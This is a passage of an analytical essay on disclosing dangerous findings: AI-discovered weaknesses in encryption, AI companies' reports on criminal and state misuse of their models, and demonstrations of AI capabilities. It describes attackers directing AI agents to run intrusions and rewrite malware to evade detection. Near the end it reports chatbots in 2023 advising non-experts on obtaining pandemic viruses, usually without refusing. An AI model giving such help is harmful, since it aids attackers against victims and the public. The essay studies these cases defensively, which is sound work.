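Anthropic released four papers on the evening of 30 November. One describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. In an assessment published the same day, the review group found that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, and that the papers contained no new way for ordinary computers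 to break the standards.

Anthropic largely settled what these papers meant by publishing them in full. Anyone could read the result and see that it was impractical, and Anthropic advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. But it also said that the main result lowered its long-term confidence in the more structured kind of lattice that both standards use. That helps designers of future standards, and it gives attackers a direction for research but nothing they can use today.

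The reassurance was accurate about the lattice papers, but it came two days before a warning about something else. A reader who had followed the rumours until Monday night could reasonably have concluded that all of them were exaggerated.

### The warning of 2 December

On Wednesday the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its press release, the NSA (2026) wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat". It also wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

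The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

The agencies' statements are compatible if they describe the danger faced by different people. A very expensive attack is a serious problem for a military command, whose enemies can pay for it, but hardly matters to someone buying shoes online. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years, but he did not mind if someone could read his Amazon purchases by then. The agencies could have made this clearer by explaining it in one document.

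That night eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, also urged everyone to migrate as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, went further. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as writing "Do not ignore this" and advising people to assume that the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves. He said that his company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details.

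By the end of Thursday, the public had heard that the threat was significant but not immediate, that everyone should hurry, and that more details would come later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) takes its headline from a US official, who added on Saturday that nobody had to hoard food.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that the government had been referring to their findings, which each company had made while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

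### What outsiders inferred from a list

By then outsiders had spent three days working out what the government had not said. On 2 December Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, published his interpretation of the detailed advisory that accompanied the press release. The advisory asked operators to record which algorithms they used and to look particularly for any outside the NSA's approved lists. Its examples included several old methods, a signature scheme called EdDSA, and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521.

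Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that these examples pointed to elliptic curves of about 256 bits. The NSA approved only P-384 and P-521, which excluded P-256, one of the most common curves on the web. The only version of EdDSA he found relevant in NIST's specifications uses a curve of about the same size as P-256, as does most of the "pairing-based" cryptography on the list. RSA was not among the examples, and the advisory accepted both RSA and P-384 as temporary choices. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

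He also noticed that the NSA now allowed people to combine ML-KEM with an older method. The agency had previously advised against such hybrids, but they are the most widely available form of post-quantum protection. He took the change as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in.

Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, read the same list and was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected those choices in the new advisory with or without a new attack. He thought the advisory was urgent because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it changes its systems. US agencies, for example, had a deadline of December 2009 to start signing their internet domain records, and some still have not.

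Like the missing fission papers that Flyorov noticed, the list is strong evidence of a problem only if it would have been unlikely to appear without one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the 256-bit curves are affected. If the NSA would have published this list with 95% probability if they were affected and 80% if they were not, the list should raise the reader's estimate only to 54%. If the list were a departure from earlier guidance, and had only a 10% chance of appearing without a problem, the estimate should rise to about 90%. Hurst's point about the earlier guidance puts the estimate nearer 54%.

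Valsorda may still be right, because he had other evidence besides the list. The new permission for hybrids was a real change, although it is better evidence of haste than of which algorithms are affected. In an update to *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), Schneier also wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. To them, a scheme is broken once an attack beats the strength its designers intended, even if nobody could run the attack in practice.

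Both engineers told readers to adopt ML-KEM hybrids first, since anyone who records today's traffic can decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. Hurst wrote that people did not need to settle the disagreement to know that. The disagreement matters more to anyone who can't move to the new standards soon and must choose an older scheme for the meantime.

### What the browser makers did

On 3 December the companies behind two major browsers brought the inference closer to public policy. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, and visitors to a site that still depends on one using P-256 would see a full-page warning. Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256, as Martin (2026) noted the next day in *Chrome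 to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave a fuller explanation but committed to less. According to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post whose title means "The curve that nobody names", Mozilla's cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They assumed there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, and thought it could be an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets of well-equipped states. Mozilla was therefore acting on much the same public clues as everyone else, so its decision may not be independent confirmation of Valsorda's reading.

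Google's decision might carry more weight, since Google reportedly made some progress on the same mathematics. But Chrome's rule would make sense even if Google was only guessing, because replacing certificates is a small burden compared with letting someone impersonate a bank.

The rule does look manageable for the web. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), Hurst counted the currently valid certificates and found that the rule affects about one in four. Nearly all of those will expire before the deadline anyway, so most website owners will get a replacement at their next renewal without noticing.

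Other systems will take longer to change. In *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), Hurst found the curve in 16 of the 19 root certificates behind caller ID in the United States, and in 21 of the 24 behind digital driving licences. Telephone carriers sign each call with a method that works only with P-256. New certificates won't help until every carrier's equipment can handle a second method. If forging those signatures became practical before then, a fraudster with a cloned voice could also show a number that the network had certified as genuine.

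Chrome's deadline also revealed more than the government had. On 3 December, Google set a date for dropping one algorithm, and two days later Anthropic and OpenAI still declined to name one. Google could have hidden this clue by dropping several schemes at once, but most websites need P-384 or RSA until post-quantum certificates are ready.

### Bitcoin and cybersecurity shares

Investors reacted before they had the details. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove that a coin's owner has authorised a payment, closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the NSA's warning. By Saturday afternoon it had fallen about 28%, to near $43,200. The joint statement that day lifted it from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 in three minutes, but the gain soon disappeared. Cybersecurity shares rose sharply during the week.

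The warning did harm by causing the fall, although investors were not necessarily wrong to react. Bitcoin would be worth much less if someone could forge its signatures, and the joint statement did not say whether the curve Bitcoin uses was affected. The fall also shows that a few vague sentences can move a great deal of money, which gives people a reason to invent more. On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive convicted of fraud, claimed there was a proof of a quantum computing result that would have startled the whole field. Mowshowitz describes this as trolling, and Mark Chen of OpenAI denied it outright.

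Denying a false rumour also has a drawback, because people will notice when the company refuses to deny the next one. OpenAI could avoid this only by never commenting on rumours, which would let false ones last longer.

### Whether to wait or to explain

Mallory Knodel thought the main failure was impatience, and said that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate." Knodel thought everyone should have waited for the disclosure, and journalists should have turned to independent cryptographers and standards bodies.

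This is good advice about the lattice papers. Nobody needed to act on them, and anyone who waited until Monday evening got a full answer from people who had studied the result. The advice is less convincing for the unpublished findings, because replacing encryption takes years and adversaries can record more traffic during each month of silence. Knodel's article, published on 3 December, concluded that there was plenty of time, based mostly on the review group's statement, which did not cover those findings.

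Christopher Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, saw the opposite problem. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he complains that the people best placed to explain the danger said almost nothing. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement late on 3 December and did not link to it from its home page. NIST said it remained confident in the post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, told organisations to speed up, and named no affected algorithm. As Soghoian understood it, academic cryptographers who knew more had promised to keep quiet. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

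Knodel's advice to trust the standards bodies was therefore hard to follow, because the main one had little to offer. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down. The browser makers' response does not support that fear so far, because Google gave websites about 15 weeks and most renewals will happen anyway. The danger is greater for hospitals or power companies, which may have old equipment and no list of the encryption it contains.

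Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and he did not claim to know. If the NSA did know, disclosing the weaknesses could have let the public migrate earlier and more calmly. He added that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

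Before the government spoke, Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had suggested a compromise in which a company with a practical attack would tell the world that the attack exists, withhold the details and allow time to migrate. The government did roughly this on 2 December, but it did not tell ordinary users which systems to replace first or how long they had.

### The requested pause

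The government had also reportedly tried to slow the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to stop this work and to limit anything further to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The NSA had made the request some weeks before that report, and before the rumours began. When Faisal's article appeared, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the story.

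On 6 December, Axios published more details in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

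Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. The Rupture Brief observed that the companies were using her argument for open research to defend findings that outsiders could not examine.

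Goldwasser and the officials disagree mostly about how an adversary would get an attack. Suppose defenders need a year to protect their most important systems. If China could get the attack only by stealing it from an American company, a six-month pause might give defenders up to six extra months. If Chinese researchers would find it themselves within eight months, the pause would not delay them, and defenders would know less about how bad the problem was. Both companies found weaknesses separately while testing new models. This favours Goldwasser, because a third group can usually make a discovery that two others have made at about the same time.

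The risk of theft is still a good reason to limit who can see the existing results, but that can be done without stopping the search for more. The request also leaked, and an adversary who reads that the NSA wanted the work stopped learns that the agency thought the work was progressing.

### What each side gained

Defenders already had replacement encryption available. Cloudflare reports ML-KEM on about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches its network, so much of the web was protected against later decryption before the warning. The warning mainly sped up migration. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, Google set its deadline, and NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. Hurst thought the advisory would also help buyers, who could cite it when a purchasing department asked why new equipment had to support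 different algorithms.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, however, referred organisations to its existing timetable, under which they should finish the most important work by the start of 2031. An administrator who looked to both countries for guidance would have found quite different timetables for the same cryptographic emergency. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped that administrator decide what to replace first more than another appeal for urgency would.

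Before 2 December, a hostile foreign intelligence agency could only suspect that AI would find weaknesses in common encryption. Afterwards it knew that two companies had used AI to find them, that the weaknesses were mathematical, and that they did not involve the post-quantum standards or lattices. If it believed Valsorda, it also knew where to look. An agency that had divided its effort equally among five families of algorithms could now put all of it into one, and perhaps search that family up to five times as fast.

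It probably gained less than that in practice. Codebreaking agencies have always had good reasons to study the most common schemes, and few other groups could pay for an expensive attack. Lewis and colleagues thought defenders could share information more freely in cases like this. The confirmation could still matter if it persuaded a government to give its mathematicians much more computing power.

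The warning was probably worth giving. Thousands of organisations have to act, so nobody could have briefed them all in secret, and traffic that has already been recorded can't be protected afterwards. The decision to leave the algorithm unnamed after browser makers had begun to abandon P-256 is harder to defend. By then a capable adversary could get most of the clue from outsiders' guesses, while ordinary defenders had to read engineers' blogs to find it. The best argument for silence is that the guesses may be wrong or incomplete, in which case an official answer would reveal much more.

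Several facts that would help decide this were still unknown on 6 December:

- **Which algorithms are affected.** No official source had named one. If RSA is also weaker than people thought, those who switch to it for now will have to move again.
- **What an attack would cost.** The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but gave no figure. A cost that only a few states could meet would justify a slower and more careful migration than one that a criminal group could meet within a year.
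- **Whether the two companies found the same weakness.** If they did, others are more likely to find it soon.
- **How long the government knew.** VandeHei wrote that private conversations with the companies had been going on since the summer. The dates of the discoveries would show how much time defenders lost.
- **Whether the warning changed what any adversary did.** An agency that redirected its codebreakers on 3 December would have no reason to say so, and the evidence may stay secret for as long as al-Zawahiri would have wished his memo to.

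## Publishing reports of criminal and state misuse

AI companies publish threat-intelligence reports on how criminals and governments have misused their models. Unlike the encryption warnings, these reports describe attacks that have already happened, so nobody can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. For the same reason, they may persuade attackers that the models are useful for attacks.

### What the reports contain

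A report usually covers who the company believes was responsible, whom they targeted, how they used AI, how well it worked and what the company did in response.

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) involves a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and threaten to release it. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The news site SecureWorld (2025) summarised the second report's figures and reported that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

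OpenAI's report of October 2026 is about Russian and Iranian propaganda. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describe its findings. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers many groups, including a partnership of criminals who planned to exploit a software flaw unknown to the software's maker.

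| Report | Targets | Scale | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions | Potentially 17 or more organisations in a month | Stolen records and ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 (figures from SecureWorld) | Technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government | About 30 organisations | AI did 80–90% of the work |
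| OpenAI, October 2026, on Russia (Antoniuk) | Opinion in Latin America, mainly about Ukraine | A fake research centre with unwitting local staff, and forged documents | Fact-checks and official denials |
| OpenAI, October 2026, on Iran (Antoniuk) | Readers of news on the US-Iran conflict | Seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets ran the articles, but social media posts got little attention |
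| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Users of a popular system-administration tool | A planned mass attack | Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack |

The last column mixes very different kinds of result. Anthropic's August report gives the ransoms demanded but not whether anyone paid. The 80–90% figure for November is the share of the work that AI did, so it does not show how many of the 30 organisations lost data.

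OpenAI did the most to check results. The Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and OpenAI compared these with what had happened. The evidence supported some of their claims. The operatives said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to news of it. But the operatives also took credit for events they did not cause.

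### What the reports leave out

The reports do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from an eight-month period and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. A reader who sees more cases than in last year's report can't tell whether misuse grew, detection improved or the company hired more investigators.

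Anthropic has also published a study that avoids some of this problem by analysing 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The sample shows what the people Anthropic caught usually do, without giving attackers an individual success story to imitate, but it leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) explained that attackers combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other traditional tools, and sometimes use several companies' models. A developer may know that somebody used its model to write a threatening letter without knowing whether they sent it.

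Outsiders can rarely check the evidence. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". That is fair for conversations that only Anthropic can read, but outsiders can check some claims against public material. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had printed the Iranian articles, yet journalists found some of them, and NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four fake authors in the Middle East Monitor.

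### Who reads them

Anthropic hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar behaviour and give governments and civil society a clearer picture of new threats. Security analysts use them. Malpedia, a malware library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists the reports under Anthropic's code names for each group of attackers.

Customers are another audience. Google's reports appear beside an invitation to request a demonstration of its security products. Selling these products gives the company a reason to present threats as new and serious, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

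### How a report could help an attacker

A report can show which tactics work. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. Editors need to know this, but propagandists can also use it to decide where to spend their money. Bostrom's search argument applies here, because the comparison lets propagandists rule out a poor option.

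A report can also name a tool or reproduce an attacker's instructions. Google's May report names several attack tools that anyone can download, and quotes the false story one group told Gemini to get help. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO notes that Anthropic's September report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. A quoted prompt is much less useful to attackers once the company can block it, although another company's model may still accept it.

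Anthropic was more careful in August 2025, when it published simulated versions of the criminal's files and replaced the commands with general descriptions. The simulated files still list several ways to make money from stolen data and pressure a victim. That list may be useful to a novice extortionist as well as to a hospital that receives a ransom note.

Publicity can also raise the status of people who run influence campaigns, who often have to impress a boss or a client. KPBS (2025) reported that Chinese propagandists were using ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their own work, and that another Chinese operation was using it to write marketing material. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire. If an AI company calls such a firm's campaign unusually sophisticated, the firm can quote that to prospective clients.

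Reports of misuse can also lower the status of the people behind it. In August 2026, OpenAI described an elaborate Russian campaign that it said seemed to have reached only small audiences. If the campaign's operators had been telling their managers it was going well, the report might have led those managers to question them.

### What publication adds to protection

Companies can take most protective steps without publishing anything, so those steps don't count as benefits of publication. In the August 2025 case, Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts, started building a classifier to detect similar activity and sent partners technical indicators, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that help defenders recognise an attacker. Google told the maker of the vulnerable tool about the flaw. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its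 *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

A few benefits did depend on publication. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how a report by Anthropic let OpenAI connect an operation to someone it had already banned. Anthropic used public reporting to find many of the accounts used by fraudulent North Korean job applicants, and private exchanges to find more. The Middle East Monitor removed the fake journalists' author pages after the October 2026 report, although the contributions on the American site Daily Kos stayed up.

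The evidence that publicity deters attackers is weaker. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the operation had returned and was also using other companies' AI to make videos. OpenAI had also exposed accounts linked to STORM-2035, an Iranian network with websites in at least four languages. The network appears as a repeat offender in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Exposure therefore doesn't always stop an operation, though it may stop some, since an operator who gives up would not appear in a later report.

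Some protective measures are also losing value. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Published indicators may therefore help defenders only briefly against such a group. Bans also work badly when attackers use stolen accounts. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

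### Whether attackers read the reports

There is good evidence that attackers read what defenders write, but not that they read these particular reports. Anthropic found that one extortionist appeared to be collecting flaw reports that honest researchers had submitted to companies, and using them to study specific targets. Google saw attackers experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 flaws that a Chinese reporting platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. It also saw a North Korean group send thousands of prompts to analyse flaws that were already public.

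All of these sources give directly usable technical details. A threat-intelligence report usually gives much less, so attackers may find it less interesting. But reading such reports now takes very little effort. Another group in the September report ran 13 AI agents that collected and summarised foreign military and government publications on a schedule. An agency with such a system could easily add AI companies' websites to its sources.

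The same group included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. People with careers like this probably read threat reports for work, and the same person may read them as a defender at one time and as an attacker at another.

Criminals also follow news about AI models. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. The group must have heard that such a model was worth having, though the source could have been a product announcement, a leak or a rumour.

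Underground forums might provide more direct evidence, because their members discuss what they have read. But researchers would have to treat advertisements with caution. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an underground service advertised as having its own AI model ran on commercial ones. A buyer who posts an Anthropic report and asks how to do what it describes would be much better evidence than a seller who may be citing one only to make a product sound impressive.

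### Why resemblance does not show copying

Anthropic's reports offer the best case that attackers copy published methods. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state group that let AI run most of an attack. In September 2026, it wrote that this way of working had "now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals. Some of the data thefts in the September report also closely resemble the extortion Anthropic had described in August 2025.

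The order of events fits copying, but several other explanations fit it too.

The models improved for everyone at the same time. A more capable agent can do more of the work of breaking into a company by itself, whether or not the criminal using it has read about a Chinese espionage campaign. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". By November 2026 the group was describing the same move from simple prompts to teams of agents. If attackers with different motives all start doing something when it becomes easy, the increased ease is the most likely reason.

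Anthropic points to another source, free attack software that now reproduces much of the November group's setup for anyone who downloads it. The software's developers may have been influenced by Anthropic's report, but they may also have been working on it already, since building such systems is an obvious thing to try.

Better detection can also increase the number of known cases. After the August 2025 case, Anthropic started building a classifier for that kind of activity, which should find more of it even if criminals behave as before. Suppose 50 criminals attempt this kind of extortion each year and a company catches 10% of them, or 5 cases. If a new classifier raises that share to 40%, the number of known cases will quadruple to 20 without anyone copying an earlier crime.

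The three questions from the al-Qaeda case apply here too. Many of the later data thefts were the work of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective already known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They may have seen Anthropic's report, but they already knew about extortion. At most, the report could have taught them to hand more of the work to AI, which they could also have learned by using the product. A large effect on this group is therefore unlikely, although a newcomer with no criminal experience might have learned more.

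### PromptLock

Even the basic facts about a case can be wrong, as with PromptLock. In late August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock used a freely available OpenAI model to write parts of its code during an attack. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to see whether antivirus products recognise them.

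Researchers at New York University, not criminals, had built the program to show that such an attack was possible, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a prototype that can plan and carry out an attack without human involvement. ESET learned who had built it two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

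ESET's mistake was smaller than the headlines suggested. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) quotes ESET's researchers as saying that the news of PromptLock's origin at NYU supported their belief that it was a proof of concept, not a working attack. They insisted that their findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known AI-powered ransomware. This is a defensible description of the program, but many readers had taken the announcement as news about criminals.

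The public record was corrected unevenly. Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its original story, which helps later readers but not people who had already repeated it. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, correctly records that the prototype caused no actual harm.

The correction could also mislead people into thinking that criminals were not using AI for extortion. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* points out that they already were. Anthropic's August report, published at almost the same time as ESET's announcement, described a month of real extortion and a criminal who used Claude to develop and sell ransomware.

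PromptLock came from a university, but the first headlines in August 2025 presented it as a criminal invention. A historian who relied on those headlines while looking for copycats could have mistaken any later copy of the university's work for a copy of a criminal's. The historian might also have suspected that PromptLock inspired the extortionist in Anthropic's report, although the extortionist had been active for weeks before ESET announced its discovery.

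### A study that would settle it

It is still unclear whether these reports lead to copying, and collecting more examples of similar attacks won't settle the question. AI companies could start with records they already have. Anthropic gives each group an artificial name, such as GTG-2002, which nobody would type without having seen it in a report or in something based on one. The company could search banned accounts' conversations for these names and for the reports' titles and distinctive sentences. It could then check whether each account's owner started using the reported tactic before or after mentioning the report.

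This search would show that some attackers read the reports, but not how many of them would have acted anyway. It would also miss everyone who read a report and didn't mention it to the model. A stronger study would vary what people see.

Suppose several companies have 40 misuse cases ready to publish, each involving a different tactic. They first warn the victims, repair what they can and send the details to trusted defenders. They then choose 20 at random to publish immediately and hold back the rest for six months. They build detectors for all 40 tactics before publishing any of the cases and leave the detectors unchanged, so that better detection isn't mistaken for copying. New models may make all the tactics more common, but this should affect both groups about equally.

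If attackers try each tactic 10 times a month on average, the companies would see about 200 attempts a month in each group. A 30% rise caused by publication would bring the published group to 260. If attempts are independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20, so a difference of 60 would be detectable within a month. But real attacks come in bursts (one gang may make dozens of attempts in a week), so the companies would probably need several months of data.

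Holding back a case for the study could leave a victim without a useful warning, so the private warnings have to come first. Attackers might also move to a model outside the study, so it would need to include several developers and, if possible, data from ordinary security firms. The results would apply only to attempts. Counting how many succeeded would show whether the people drawn in were capable of doing harm.

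### Rules for editing a report

Until somebody runs such a study, an author has to assume that some attackers will read the report and that most legitimate readers need only part of the detail. The following rules reduce the risk from attackers without making the report useless.

1. Warn victims and the makers of affected products before publishing. If a flaw is still open, leave out anything that would help someone find it.
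2. Describe failure as carefully as success. State whether a victim paid, whether anyone saw the propaganda and how much work humans still had to do. If you know only what a criminal demanded, do not let it look like income.
3. Keep prompts, code and the names of attack tools for the people who will use them to detect attacks. Most can go to security teams privately. Publish one only if you can name defenders who need it and whom you can't reach another way.
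4. Avoid giving attackers a reputation. A dull number is better than a dramatic name, and a criminal's chosen nickname belongs in the report only if it will help someone identify them. "First" and "most sophisticated" are compliments, so use them only when they change what defenders should do.
5. Explain how you know that the attacker was real. If you found a program on a public website but no victim, ask whether a researcher could have made it before calling it criminal. If you were wrong, correct the headline as well as adding a note at the bottom.
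6. Give the reader a denominator, such as how many accounts you banned for similar behaviour and how you chose the case. If you can't publish one, explain why the case is unusual.
7. Tell defenders what to do. A hospital administrator who finishes the report should know whether to change something that day.

For example, an author might write this about a hypothetical attack: "In the first operation of its kind, a hacker known as Nightfall used a free AI tool to hit 17 hospitals, demanding up to $500,000 from each." This publicizes the hacker's alias, presents the attack as a first, and suggests that it made a lot of money, but it includes nothing hospitals could use to protect themselves.

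The author could instead write: "A criminal used an AI agent to steal data from 17 hospitals through staff accounts that had no second login step. We know of no hospital that paid. We have closed the accounts and contacted all 17 hospitals. Others should require a second login step for remote access and can ask us for the technical indicators." This version is longer and less exciting. An attacker can still learn from it that weak logins are worth trying, but attackers have known that for decades.

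## Showing dangerous capabilities to legislators and the public

Officials often misunderstand abstract warnings about AI. A senior US Defense Department official once assured Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. But Russell had been warning about cheap weapons that choose their own targets and that one person could launch by the thousand. He decided to make a film because, as he told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, if this official had no clue, then probably nobody else did either.

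Films like this are one kind of capability demonstration, a staged display of what an AI system can do, meant to convince an audience that a danger is real. At a demonstration for Congress in September 2026, Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that, unlike reading a briefing paper, typing in an attack and seeing the answer is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". The quote comes from an account by NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska that gave demonstrations at the event. Allende's department funds the centre, so he had a reason to praise the method.

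### "Slaughterbots"

Russell's film, "Slaughterbots", lasts just under eight minutes. In it, a company executive on stage shows off a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. Terrorists later get hold of such drones and commit massacres. All the drones are computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, paid for the film. Russell presented it in Geneva in November 2017, at a campaign event during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*).

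The film had more than 2 million views within about six weeks, but the talks ended with only an agreement to keep talking. Russell called this a small victory because the process requires consensus, so any country could have blocked it. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, called for a ban, but a bloc of that size had probably settled its position before the film appeared.

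Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, thought the film *Slaughterbots* worked as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he objected that its slick production hid leaps of logic. In the film, armies build the drones and terrorists quickly acquire enough of them for mass killings around the world.

Russell's interview partly supports this objection. He had good reasons to think the weapon was feasible, because all the components existed and he guessed that a crash programme could combine them in less than two years. But he said that a small group had no real reason to make its drones autonomous, since people could fly a few dozen by hand. The massacres in the film therefore depend on somebody mass-producing the drones and then losing control of them. A viewer can't tell which parts of the story Russell would defend as realistic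 engineering and which the scriptwriters needed for the plot.

In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, Lee complained that the film tried to scare its viewers into action, but it may have added little to their fear. Carpenter, a political scientist, found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" in a survey did not change Americans' support for a campaign against them. The label did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign.

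There is no good evidence that "Slaughterbots" drew anyone to the weapon it depicts. Swissinfo reports that the arms company Elbit made a promotional video of an attack drone, which shocked the Zurich roboticist Davide Scaramuzza because it looked so much like his own research, but nothing connects that video to the film. An arms company with military customers hardly needs a campaigner's film to think of autonomous drones. An amateur might get the idea from the film, but would then have to do engineering that Russell thought would take a good team of doctoral students.

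### Students, chatbots and pandemics

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who left citations on horsepox out of his own article, later helped publish *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a class at MIT in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots listed viruses that specialists take seriously and gave advice on obtaining them, usually without refusing.

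The exercise had no comparison group working with only a search engine, and nobody tried to follow the advice in a laboratory. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. The exercise shows that chatbots gave out this information in 2023, but not that they gave the students an advantage.

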